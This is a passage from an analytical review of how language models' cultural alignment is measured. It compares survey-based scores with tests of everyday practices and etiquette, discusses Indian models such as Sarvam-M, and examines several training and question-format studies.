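The two tests of practices agree moderately with each other, but both correlate negatively with the survey scores. The models whose survey answers were closest to Indian opinion tended to score lowest on the two tests. The correlation with NormAd scores is still negative, at −0.76, when similarity to Indian opinion is measured from the country-prompted survey answers, which are a fairer match for NormAd's country condition.

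The strongest correlations are with NormAd's rule-of-thumb condition, where a model needs hardly any cultural knowledge. The five models whose survey answers are closest to Indian opinion (Gajendra, Aryabhatta, Airavata, Nanda and Llama 2) are also the five worst at applying a rule they have just been given. They got at most 43% of the Indian stories right, while every other model got at least 63%. It is more likely that something about weak models raises their survey scores than that understanding Indian opinion makes a model worse at following a stated rule.

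### How a weak model can look well aligned

A model that can't make sense of a question tends to spread its answers over the options or pick one for an irrelevant reason, such as its position. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, on topics such as health insurance and employment, to 43 models. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different answer orders, the models without instruction training gave nearly equal probability to every option. Instruction-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still more evenly spread than those of any human population in the comparison.

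As a result, models seemed to best represent whichever group had the most evenly divided opinions, regardless of their training text. Agarwal and colleagues also averaged over the orders of the options. If they averaged the answers before comparing them with people's, a model that always picked the first option would appear to split its answers evenly among the options.

The Indian data fit this explanation well. Across the eleven models, similarity to Indian opinion correlates with similarity to American opinion at 0.94 (again not a figure from the paper). The questions were chosen because Indians and Americans disagree about them, so a model whose answers closely matched Indian opinion should be further from American opinion. Evenly spread answers would be fairly close to both. Four of the models are closer to Indian opinion than Americans are, although the choice of questions keeps the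 Americans' similarity low, at 0.48.

Translating the questions into Hindi provides another check because only the language changes, not the model. Similarity to Indian opinion rose slightly for nine of the eleven models and stayed the same for the other two. On CulturalBench, all twelve models got fewer Indian questions right in Hindi, and accuracy fell by about 16 points on average. Llama 2 fell from 57% to 27%, close to guessing. Hindi may have brought out slightly more Indian opinions, as intended. But it also made the models less competent, and less confident answers would have raised their similarity too.

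The tilt is less vulnerable because evenly spread answers are close to those of both countries, so the two similarities largely cancel out. Weak models therefore score near neutral, as Gajendra, Airavata and Aryabhatta do. But a tilt near zero can mean either that a model holds a balanced mixture of Indian and American opinions or that it has no consistent opinions at all. An accuracy test can help separate these cases, which look the same in the survey score, because a model that guesses scores close to chance. Airavata got 41% on Indian norms and 42% on American ones even with the rule in the prompt, so it is much more likely to have no consistent opinions than a balanced mixture.

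Agarwal and colleagues don't report how evenly each model spread its answers, so the explanation remains unproven. The scores would be much easier to interpret if the paper also gave the similarity and tilt of a hypothetical model that assigns equal probability to every option.

Weak models also don't fully explain the negative correlations. Without the five models that failed to apply stated rules, the correlation between similarity to Indian opinion and CulturalBench scores changes from −0.47 to +0.77, while the correlation with scores in NormAd's country condition stays negative at −0.55. Only six models are left, so either figure could be due to chance. But the positive correlation suggests that competent models that know more about India might also be more similar to Indian opinion.

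### Sarvam-M and the other retrained models

Sarvam-M is the most interesting of the Indian models because it is competent enough for its answers to be informative. It scores nearly as high as GPT-4o on CulturalBench's questions about India (79% against 85%), and it is the closest of the Indian models to India on the map. Yet when the prompt gives only the country, it has the lowest NormAd score of all twelve models on Indian norms, while its base model, Mistral 3.1, has the highest.

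In one Indian story, Emily is helping set the table at a friend's house and passes the salt with her left hand. Mistral correctly judges this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepts it every time, despite its extra training on Indian languages.

The table compares each retrained Indian model with its base model.

| Base model → Indian model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | CulturalBench, India (%) | NormAd, country alone, India (%) |
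|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81 → 79 | 61 → 35 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50 → 53 | 48 → 38 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57 → 52 | 36 → 36 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57 → 45 | 36 → 37 |

Similarity to Indian opinion rose in all four cases, which would have looked like a clear improvement to a developer who tracked only that score. But similarity to American opinion also rose, and the scores on Indian practices mostly fell or barely moved. For Sarvam-M, the lean towards American opinion hardly changed (from 0.10 to 0.11), the score for knowledge of India fell slightly, and the score for judging Indian manners fell from 61% to 35%.

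Some of Sarvam-M's loss on NormAd may be unrelated to India. Its score on prompts that stated the rule also fell, from 78% to 64%, so it became worse at applying norms it had been given. But its score on American norms rose from 56% to 60% when the prompt gave only the country, which a general decline wouldn't explain. It may have become more lenient, as Emily's story suggests. Agarwal and colleagues don't report separate results for acceptable and unacceptable conduct, which would show whether it became more lenient.

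Another weakness is that Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with instruction-trained versions of their base models, whereas developers often start from a version that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. They argue that instruction training adds no new facts, so the comparison of knowledge is still fair. This argument is less convincing for the opinion test, because instruction training can change how evenly a model's answers are spread, which affects similarity.

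Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data are the cause. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English examples into Indian languages for instruction training and added little original Hindi material, such as about 6,000 how-to articles. Translated examples can teach a model Hindi grammar without changing its American assumptions about dinner or family. The study doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't compare models that differ only in their training data. Krutrim-2 still leans towards American opinion, even though an Indian company seems to have trained it from scratch.

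### Two countries and a few dozen questions

With 29 Indian stories, each is worth more than three percentage points, and Sarvam-M's loss of 26 points amounts to seven or eight stories. Asking the same question 120 times measures a model's answer to it precisely but doesn't show how the model would do on other questions about India. Agarwal and colleagues seem to have counted every run as a separate observation, since they report a drop of about five points over 46 questions as significant at the 0.001 level. The uncertainty about how models would do on questions about India in general is much larger than that significance level implies.

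The comparison also covers only India and the United States, and each test treats India as a single culture. *Common to Whom?* (2026) found that when a question doesn't name a region, models choose the practices of Central and North India more often than chance, and most models choose those of West and East India less often. A model's score for "India" may therefore depend on which Indians wrote and checked the questions.

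The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and all except GPT-4o have at most 24 billion parameters. Agarwal and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that developers promote these models as culturally grounded and are already building larger successors. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 questions based on the WVS to newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Indian answers as the target when the questions are in Hindi. Models this capable are less likely to answer at random, so running practice tests on them too would show whether the negative correlations also appear in stronger models.

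### Writing essays with an Indian or a global model

Agarwal and colleagues also ran an experiment with 115 Indian participants to see whether the differences matter in everyday use. Each participant wrote four essays on subjects like a favourite food or festival. Some wrote without AI, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o, Sarvam-M, or Sarvam-M with an instruction that it was assisting an Indian user. The researchers used an OpenAI program that represents texts as numbers to measure how similar the AI-assisted essays were to the unassisted ones.

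The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.28 standard deviations. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian raised the similarity only to 0.578, which is not a significant improvement. Participants could ignore the model's suggestions, so the measure also reflects their own choices.

The suggestions themselves differed more. When participants wrote about food or public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, it suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. When the model was given the instruction about an Indian user, all of its first suggestions were Indian, though it still described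 them in stock phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

Sarvam-M therefore contains plenty of information about India, as its CulturalBench score suggests, but its answers rarely use it unless the prompt calls for it. CulturalBench can't reveal this because its questions name the country. The default survey prompts don't, and Sarvam-M's American-leaning answers to them are consistent with its tendency to suggest pizza. The experiment covered only two models, so it can't show whether a model's leaning on surveys generally predicts what it suggests. Sarvam-M scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on essay similarity, but GPT-4o scores higher on both tests of practices.

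## Training on one kind of material and testing on the other

In the Indian data, some models probably looked well aligned on the opinion questions only because they were weak. Comparing a model before and after training avoids much of this problem, because its size and original training text stay the same. If survey scores and situated scores measure the same ability, training that improves one should also improve the other.

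Such an experiment can still mislead in two ways. A developer can raise a model's survey score by having it memorise the survey's answers, without otherwise changing its cultural alignment. If the situated score then stays flat, the two tests might still agree for models that haven't memorised the answers. Training can also raise both scores for reasons unrelated to culture, for instance by teaching a model to reply with one of the options it was given.

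Training on CultureBank's customs slightly improved models' survey answers. The Indian models, however, moved closer to Indian opinion mostly without doing better on tests of Indian practices.

### From survey answers to offensive comments

CultureLLM, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, trains models directly on survey answers. It pairs WVS questions with a culture's average answers and uses GPT-4 Turbo to generate more examples with similar meanings. One survey question is whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life.

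Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, used this method to test whether survey training helps with other tasks. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, including Arabic (Iraq and Jordan), Korean, Turkish and Spanish (Argentina and Mexico). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves without altering its original weights. Besides the WVS data, they tried Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd's stories, including their rules and explanations.

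The researchers tested the adapters on 59 datasets containing 68,607 texts, mostly online comments that people had labelled as offensive, hateful or neither. NormAd is therefore only training material here, and the study measures neither survey answers nor etiquette. Recognising a Turkish insult depends heavily on knowing Turkish slang, and plenty of insults would offend people anywhere. The datasets are also only loosely matched to cultures. A collection of Reddit posts counts as Korean, and a few datasets are about spam.

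The score is F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are offensive with the share of offensive texts that the model flags. Survey training raised the average F1 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions, from 23.8 to 27.2. Some of that gain probably came from the model giving fewer invalid answers, such as repeating the question. Their share fell from 20% to 15%. In the instruction-trained version, invalid answers fell from 21% to 11%, but F1 also fell, from 30.0 to either 28.0 or 29.6, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

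### The distinctiveness score

If survey training teaches a model about Korea, the Korean adapter should score higher than the Turkish adapter on the Korean test. Adilazuarda and colleagues measure this with a distinctiveness score. For each culture, they divide the F1 of its own adapter by the highest F1 that any adapter gets on that culture's test, then average the results.

Suppose there are only two cultures, with these invented F1 scores:

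| | Korean test | Turkish test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 24 |
| Turkish adapter | 50 | 30 |

The ratio is 40/50 = 0.80 for Korean and 30/30 = 1 for Turkish, so distinctiveness, the average of the two, is 0.90. The score is high even though the Turkish adapter is better on both tests and the Korean one has no special strength in Korean. Two identical adapters would score the maximum of 1, because they would tie for first place on every test. The score therefore doesn't distinguish complete specialisation from none.

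The next table shows F1 and distinctiveness for the three instruction-trained models.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 40.4 | 49.1 |
| WVS | 29.6 / 0.76 | 39.2 / 0.81 | 48.1 / 0.92 |
| NormAd | 38.4 / 0.85 | 37.1 / 0.79 | 48.3 / 0.91 |
| WVS and Wikipedia | 31.2 / 0.78 | 37.3 / 0.80 | 46.0 / 0.90 |
| WVS and NormAd | 40.9 / 0.89 | 40.0 / 0.83 | 47.7 / 0.94 |
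| All three | 38.2 / 0.76 | 37.9 / 0.73 | 44.1 / 0.86 |

Adding NormAd's etiquette data to the survey data raised Llama's F1 on offensive comments from 29.6 to 40.9 and its distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89. Gemma and Qwen changed little. Every trained version of those two models scored below the untrained one, so neither survey answers nor etiquette helped them with this task.

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that stories preserve the differences between cultures better than surveys alone do. Their results for Llama support this only in part. With survey training alone, the Spanish adapter came first on eight of the ten tests, including the Arabic one, where the Arabic adapter scored only 42% as high. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best for their own cultures. After the researchers added NormAd to the training data, only the Spanish adapter was, even though distinctiveness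 rose.

Applying the same ratio to adapters tested on other cultures helps explain this. Their average rose from 0.72 to 0.81, while the average for matching adapters rose from 0.76 to 0.89. About two-thirds of the improvement in distinctiveness therefore came from adapters becoming more alike in quality. The remaining third is consistent with NormAd teaching the model something specific to each culture.

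The comparison between NormAd and Wikipedia is also uneven because NormAd supplied about four and a half times as much text and some of the Wikipedia articles were about the wrong country. The article for the American adapter describes England, and the one for the Brazilian adapter describes Portugal.

### Survey training and everyday knowledge

A test of everyday knowledge is closer to a situated benchmark than a collection of insults is. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained models on several cultural datasets, including CultureLLM's, and tested them on the WVS and on the ordinary and harder versions of CulturalBench. Their WVS score measures how closely a model's answers match those people in a culture actually gave, and higher is better.

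Training on CultureLLM's data raised the WVS score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 59.7 to 65.5, with gains in seven of eight cultures. Its CulturalBench score barely changed in the ordinary form (72.0 to 71.8) and fell in the harder one (38.9 to 34.8). The larger Gemma 3 27B gained two points on the WVS and lost between zero and two on each form of CulturalBench. A developer who tracked only the survey score would have seen a clear improvement in Qwen, even though CulturalBench showed no gain in its knowledge of everyday life.

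This is the most direct evidence that a better survey score doesn't necessarily bring better knowledge of practices. It is weaker evidence about models that weren't trained on survey answers. CultureLLM's training examples come from the WVS itself, which Yao and colleagues say gives it an inherent advantage on similar questions. The training may have raised only the model's score on such questions.

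### From simulated conversations to survey answers

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) worked in the opposite direction, training on situations and testing on surveys. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, they trained small models on simulated conversations and then gave them survey questions. Their method has four main steps and draws on the idea that people acquire a culture by imitating others and learning what others intend.

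1. GPT-4 adapts social scenarios to a country, for instance by moving a conversation from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Some new scenarios draw on the Cultural Atlas, which is also NormAd's source.
2. Llama 3.1 70B plays both characters, each with a private goal.
3. GPT-4 filters out poor conversations, and a model describes the intention behind each remark.
4. A smaller model trains on the conversations and the intentions.

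In one Chinese example, a security guard directs a tourist to the toilets in a shopping mall and offers to walk him there. According to the note on the guard's intention, he offers because Chinese custom requires respect towards an older person. The guard is 35 and the tourist 45, so this explanation may be a stereotype applied to ordinary helpfulness. After filtering, the training set contained 69 to 143 conversations per country, with the fewest for Japan and the most for the United Kingdom.

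The models answered 44 WVS questions on social values, norms and stereotypes while playing 1,000 real respondents from each country, using their demographic details. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' answers and the population's, where lower is better. The averages over the seven models are calculated from the published scores.

| Country | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | Average of seven models, before → after | Models that improved |
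|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.596 → 0.546 | 0.610 → 0.576 | 6 of 7 |
| Germany | 0.672 → 0.494 | 0.611 → 0.557 | 7 of 7 |
| Japan | 0.572 → 0.502 | 0.601 → 0.574 | 7 of 7 |
| Mexico | 0.539 → 0.463 | 0.522 → 0.490 | 5 of 7 |
| United Kingdom | 0.627 → 0.551 | 0.586 → 0.581 | 4 of 7 |

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most overall, and it improved in all five countries. Qwen 2.5 7B, which started out closest to the populations, got slightly worse on average (0.482 to 0.488). The average gain for the United Kingdom was close to zero.

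As with CultureBank, the improvement could mean only that a model's answers had become more evenly spread. But Liu and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the same answer as the person it was playing. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rose from 32% to 40%, which would be unlikely if its answers had only become more random.

They also ran the kind of control experiment that CultureBank lacked, training the same model on other material in the same format. Training on mathematics problems lowered the divergence only from 0.601 to 0.590, or to 0.582 when the problems came with follow-up questions, while training on the social conversations lowered it to 0.511. Practice at answering in a conversation therefore accounts for only a small part of the gain.

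Two further controls used conversations about cultural facts. In one, models discussed passages from Wikipedia, and in the other they played characters who shared what they knew about topics such as kung pao chicken. Neither helped, with divergences of 0.601 and 0.613. This is weak evidence that learning the kind of facts BLEnD tests doesn't improve survey answers, but it comes from one model, and some of the training used a few hundred conversations at most.

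The social conversations were not independent of surveys, however. The prompts that generated them described each country using Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is built from WVS answers. A character from Germany may have behaved as she did because the prompt described how Germans answer value surveys. The models could then have learned survey results indirectly from the conversations. Generating the same scenarios without those descriptions would show how much of the gain depends on them. Liu and colleagues tested the trained models only on the WVS, so the study also can't show whether the models became better at judging etiquette.

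### From word associations to both tests

A researcher can avoid training a model specifically for either test by using a third kind of material. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used word associations, which are the first words that come to mind when people see a cue such as "red". British respondents tend to think of anger ("see red"), while Australians are more likely to mention bureaucracy ("red tape").

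Dai and colleagues took 881 cue words with responses from the United States, the United Kingdom, Oceania and China, and used 70% of them for training. Their method, CultureSteer, trains a model to predict the responses. It also adds a separate adjustment for each culture, which shifts the model's internal representation of a text before the model generates the next word. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then tested both on the WVS and BLEnD.

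| Model and culture | WVS, before → after | BLEnD, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, United States | 53.6 → 51.1 | 46.3 → 50.5 |
| Llama, United Kingdom | 51.7 → 53.9 | 43.2 → 48.9 |
| Llama, Oceania | 51.4 → 53.3 | not tested |
| Llama, China | 49.1 → 53.1 | 41.7 → 47.9 |
| Qwen, United States | 47.7 → 51.4 | 62.7 → 68.9 |
| Qwen, United Kingdom | 48.3 → 51.6 | 57.9 → 62.9 |
| Qwen, Oceania | 46.6 → 52.4 | not tested |
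| Qwen, China | 46.9 → 49.0 | 52.8 → 56.6 |

Dai and colleagues measured both scores in six cases, and both rose in five of them. In the sixth, Llama's fit with the United States, the survey score fell by 2.5 points while the BLEnD score rose by 4.2. Neither test resembles the training material, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result. This makes it better evidence for a shared ability than a gain from training on survey answers would be.

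The shared ability need not be cultural, though. Dai and colleagues started from base versions of the two models, so training could have improved their ability to answer questions of any kind. Their analysis also suggests that much of what the models learned was general. On American associations, Llama's score for its top three guesses rose from 12.4 to 36.3 without the culture-specific adjustment and to 38.1 with it. The adjustment did more for Qwen on Chinese associations, where the score for its top ten guesses rose from 17.2 to 33.5 without it and to 44.9 with it. Repeating the WVS and BLEnD tests with the adjustment for the wrong country would show whether the gains on those tests also depend on culture.

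### Examples chosen to represent a culture

Yao and colleagues' own method, CAReDiO, is less tied to any one kind of test. It starts with questions on a range of cultural topics and has a model propose answers. The model then plays 21 people, 15 of them ordinary members of the culture and six of them experts and researchers, and rates how strongly each answer reflects the culture. A second score favours answers that differ from those for other cultures. The model rewrites the questions to bring out better answers and repeats the process. Typical themes in the resulting data are filial piety for China and inclusiveness for the United States.

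The model being trained usually writes the examples too, so it can't learn new facts from them, only how to use what it already knows more consistently. Even so, the training raised both kinds of score in all three models. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 59.7 to 65.3 on the WVS and from 38.9 to 40.2 on the harder form of CulturalBench. GPT-4.1 gained about nine points on the WVS and four on the harder form of CulturalBench. On the ordinary form of CulturalBench, the gains were at most 1.5 points.

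The table compares the methods. Changes are in points relative to the untrained model, except for the conversations, which are measured by divergence. For CulturalBench, the figure in brackets is the change on the harder form.

| Training material and model | Survey score | Other score | Cultures that improved | Did both rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM's survey answers, Qwen 2.5 7B | WVS +5.8 | CulturalBench −0.2 (−4.1) | 7 of 8 on WVS, 7 of 14 (6 of 14) on CulturalBench | No |
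| CultureLLM's survey answers, Gemma 3 27B | WVS +2.2 | CulturalBench −1.7 (−0.3) | 4 of 8, 8 of 14 (9 of 14) | No |
| WVS and NormAd, Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Offensiveness +10.9 | Average of ten | Unknown |
| Simulated conversations, Llama 3.1 8B | Divergence −0.090 (better) | Not tested | China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, UK | Unknown |
| Word associations, Llama 3.1 8B | WVS −2.5 to +4.0 | BLEnD +4.2 to +6.3 | Both up for UK and China | Yes, except for US |
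| Word associations, Qwen 2.5 7B | WVS +2.1 to +5.7 | BLEnD +3.7 to +6.2 | Both up for US, UK and China | Yes |
| CAReDiO, Qwen 2.5 7B | WVS +5.6 | CulturalBench +1.5 (+1.3) | 8 of 8, 11 of 14 (11 of 14) | Yes |
| CAReDiO, Gemma 3 27B | WVS +3.2 | CulturalBench +0.5 (+2.3) | 6 of 8, 10 of 14 (10 of 14) | Yes |
| CAReDiO, GPT-4.1 | WVS +8.8 | CulturalBench +0.5 (+4.1) | 8 of 8, 10 of 14 (11 of 14) | Yes |

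Both scores rose mainly when the training material was something other than surveys or facts about daily life. No method was tested on both the WVS and NormAd, which covers etiquette, so the "other score" in every row measures everyday knowledge or offensiveness.

Yao and colleagues tried seven training sets, so their results can show whether the sets that most improved the survey score also most improved everyday knowledge. For Qwen, the correlation between WVS scores and scores on the harder form of CulturalBench is only 0.29. For Gemma it is 0.94, but this depends almost entirely on one set of web texts, which cut Gemma's CulturalBench score from 47 to 18 and also gave it the lowest WVS score. Without that set, the correlation is 0.18. Damaging a model lowers both scores, but among the undamaged models, the survey score is a poor predictor of everyday knowledge.

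### Cultural fit or answer format

Gains on either test could come from better instruction following. Survey training is especially likely to have this effect because survey questions are multiple choice. Adilazuarda and colleagues gave their adapted models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology. After training on NormAd alone, Llama gave invalid answers 72% of the time. After training on NormAd and the WVS together, it gave no invalid answers, and its F1 rose from 19.6 to 50.4. The survey answers are unlikely to have taught it these subjects, so the gain probably came from better instruction following.

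Answer format doesn't explain all of the changes in score, though. When the researchers added NormAd to Llama's survey data, invalid answers on the offensiveness tests fell only from 10.8% to 8.9%, too little to explain an 11-point rise in F1. Survey training eliminated Gemma's invalid answers, which had been above 10%, but its F1 still fell by about a point.

Format can also make training look harmful. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen on CultureBank's customs, its score on the ordinary form of CulturalBench hardly changed (72.0 to 72.3), but its score on the harder form fell from 38.9 to 27.3. Both forms use the same questions, so the model is unlikely to have forgotten the customs. It may have become too ready to call a statement true, which would lower its score on the harder form, where it must reject three options out of four. Its WVS score rose by 2.8 points, so whether the WVS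 and CulturalBench agree about the effect of this training depends on which form of CulturalBench is used.

Sometimes an instruction works as well as training. When Yao and colleagues told the untrained Qwen to play someone from the culture, its WVS score rose to 65.0, nearly as high as after training on data from CultureLLM (65.5) or CAReDiO (65.3). With the instruction, GPT-4.1 scored 69.9 on the WVS and 63.5 on the harder form of CulturalBench, compared with 69.7 and 63.5 after CAReDiO training. Much of the gain in survey scores may therefore come from the model adopting a different point of view, as with the Portuguese model Gervásio, rather than from new knowledge. On CulturalBench, however, the smaller Qwen scored 40.2 after CAReDiO training but 36.7 with the instruction alone.

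Better formatting or instruction following should help a model with every country, whereas cultural learning should help most with the country it was trained on. Yao and colleagues tested this for China, Japan and South Korea, using opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Models trained on CAReDiO's data were 5.3 points more accurate when tested on the country they were trained on than when tested on a different one. With CulturePark, another dataset based on WVS answers, the difference was only 2.4 points, and for China it disappeared. CAReDiO's training therefore seems to have taught the models something specific to each country's opinions. Training models on one country's survey answers, then comparing their accuracy on NormAd's stories about that country and about others, would test whether such learning extends to etiquette.

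## The same value asked as a survey question and as a situation

The WVS covers God, trust and petitions, while NormAd covers gifts and table manners. If models' scores on the two barely correlate, the difference in content could be the cause, because a model may be accurate about a country's religious views but not its etiquette. The difference in form could also be the cause, because a model may respond differently to a general question and a concrete situation about the same value. The table separates these two explanations.

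| | Survey question | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | How important is God in your life? | Your company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Do you support this? |
| Table manners | How acceptable is it to eat with the left hand, from 1 to 10? | Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home. Is that acceptable? |

WVS is in the top-left cell and NormAd is in the bottom-right, so the two differ in both content and form. Isolating the effect of form requires a comparison within one row, which several studies have made for values.

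### One value in seven forms

Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, kept the survey questions but varied how freely models could answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the ten questions behind the cultural map into dilemmas. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values a model endorses with the actions it chooses, using a method called ValueActionLens. The next table shows how religious belief would be asked about in each of these formats.

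| Form | What the model has to answer | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | How important is God in your life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very)? | Number |
| Reversed | The same question, but 1 means very important and 10 not at all | Number |
| Forced open-ended | Give an opinion on "God is very important in our lives" and take a clear stance | Text |
| Unconstrained | Give an opinion on the same sentence and speak freely | Text |
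| Dilemma | Support or oppose replacing religious holidays with elective ones | A or B |
| Stated value | As someone from Egypt, in the context of work, agree or disagree with being devout | Four-point scale |
| Action | As the same person, leave a long meeting to pray or stay until it ends | One of two |

The first four rows follow Kabir and colleagues, and the fifth follows Dang and colleagues. The last two use the ValueActionLens format with an invented pair of actions.

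Kabir and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer the first four versions as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin. It rated God as fairly important on the normal scale (6) but fairly unimportant on the reversed one (8, which corresponds to 3 on the normal scale). In the forced open-ended version, it wrote that it wouldn't see spirituality as a universal necessity, and in the unconstrained version, it wrote that the importance of God is subjective.

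The open-ended versions also change the question slightly. The survey asks how important God is to the respondent, whereas the open-ended version makes a claim about "our lives", which a devout person could reject out of respect for others. The abortion statement is that it is "always justifiable", and someone who would choose 7 out of 10 on the survey might well disagree with that. Even when a study keeps the value fixed, changing the form of the question changes some of its content.

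### Freer answers to the same questions

Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1 on the ten map questions, with each model answering as a man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States. GPT-4o converted the free-form answers into survey options. The score gives partial credit based on how close the model's answer is to the country's. If the country's answer is 9 on a ten-point scale and the model's is 6, the model scores 1 − 3/9, or 67%.

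The averages below cover all five models with English prompts. They don't appear in the paper but follow from its published scores.

| Country | Closed (%) | Reversed (%) | Forced open-ended (%) | Unconstrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69 | 71 | 60 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 73 | 73 | 78 | 72 |
| United States | 59 | 55 | 69 | 67 |
| Average | 67 | 66 | 69 | 70 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when they can answer more freely. The averages support this for the United States but barely do for the other two countries. One of the two freer forms gave the best score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, but there are only four forms, so chance alone would produce about seven or eight. The results for Bengali prompts are also doubtful because, for all five models, three of the four scores are identical to the English scores for the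 neighbouring form, which is probably a copying error.

Changing the form also changes how the models rank. In the three-country average, GPT-4o is second and Llama 3.3 fourth with closed questions, and they swap places in the unconstrained form. DeepSeek-R1 is first and Mistral Large 2 last in both. The correlation between the two sets of averages is about 0.43, a rough figure because it is based on only five models and ten questions. If closed and free answers to the same questions agree only this well, a WVS survey score and a NormAd etiquette score could correlate weakly even if both measured the same cultural fit.

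For Hofstede's questionnaire, the researchers compared the order of a model's six dimension scores with the order of the country's. With English prompts, the average correlation for the United States rose from 0.35 in the closed form to 0.75 in the unconstrained one. It stayed at 0.38 for Bangladesh and went from −0.28 to −0.04 for Germany. Here the rewording changes whom the question is about. The original asks how important pleasant colleagues are to the respondent, while the open version asks whether they are of utmost importance "for the Germans". A model may be more accurate when it describes a nation than when it answers as one of its citizens.

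Free answers also let a model avoid taking a position. About 5% of answers given as a German and 5% to 7% given as an American fitted none of the survey options, mostly on God and abortion. None did for Bangladesh, or for the Philippines, which the researchers added as a check. They interpret the evasions as a sign of secular societies that leave such matters to the individual. A simpler possibility is that the model's answers reflect chatbots' usual tendency to avoid discussing religion, except when the role suggests a definite answer, which the Western roles do not.

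### Dilemmas on the cultural map

Dang and colleagues used situations more specific than an open-ended question about God. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas in which a person in a family, workplace or legal setting must choose between opposite answers to a WVS question. They kept 600 dilemmas and used half for testing. Their three models are small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with three to four billion parameters.

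They place a model on the map in three steps.

1. Read the probabilities the model gives to options A and B, and take the share that goes to the secular or self-expressive option.
2. Average this share over the dilemmas for the same WVS question.
3. Stretch the average to fit the question's scale, then calculate the map position from all ten results.

Suppose a model gives the secular option an average of 80% in the dilemmas about God. Its score for the importance of God on the ten-point WVS scale is then 10 − 0.8 × 9 = 2.8.

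When asked directly, all three models were already in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, and the dilemmas moved them further in that direction. The researchers argue that dilemmas reveal preferences that direct questions hide. Their claim about direct questions has some support, since Llama refused 30% of them when given a detailed description of the person it was playing, and 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10.

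But the third step could produce part of the shift by itself, because it treats the share of secular choices as a rating. A person who rates God at 5 might still choose the secular option in eight dilemmas out of ten, because most decisions at work don't depend on faith. The formula would then give that person a 2.8 as well. To check this, researchers would need to place people on the map using their own answers to the dilemmas, but the national positions come only from surveys.

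The effect of naming a country is easier to interpret, because the same formula applies before and after. The models' average distance from Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam, again calculated from the published distances, was 2.82 by default and 2.75 when they were prompted as residents of each country. The improvement was statistically significant in only one of 12 cases. In *Prompt Programming*, by contrast, naming the country brought direct survey answers much closer to the target. Its models were generally much larger, so the form of the question may not be the only reason for the difference.

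Dang and colleagues also described the country's typical survey answers in the prompt, for instance that the person considers God very important and is very proud of their nationality. This reduced the average distance only to 2.24. Gemma's distance from Vietnam fell from 3.05 to 1.18, but Llama moved slightly away from Mexico. Even with most of the relevant survey answers in the prompt, the models often chose differently in the dilemmas. *The Culture Within* suggests that open-ended advice is harder still, since a stated value helps models less there than when they choose between options.

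The descriptions may mistakenly reverse the happiness scale. The Danish person is "not very happy" and the Mexican "not at all happy", although both nations usually report high levels of happiness.

### Stated values and chosen actions

ValueActionLens covers many more values. Shen, Clark and Mitra took 56 from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including honesty, wealth, obedience and choosing one's own goals. They paired each value with every combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as work, religion and health. For each pairing, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

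A model first says how far it agrees with the value as someone from the country, and later chooses between the two actions. Each task has eight differently worded prompts, and the researchers average the answers and put them on a scale where 0 means agreement and 1 disagreement. The distance is the absolute difference between the two averages:

distance = |stated value − chosen action|

Suppose a model's statements on being devout average 0.25, which is fairly strong agreement. If it chooses the action that goes against devoutness in six of the eight versions, its action score is 0.75 and the distance between the two scores is 0.5. A country's distance for a value is the average over the 11 topics.

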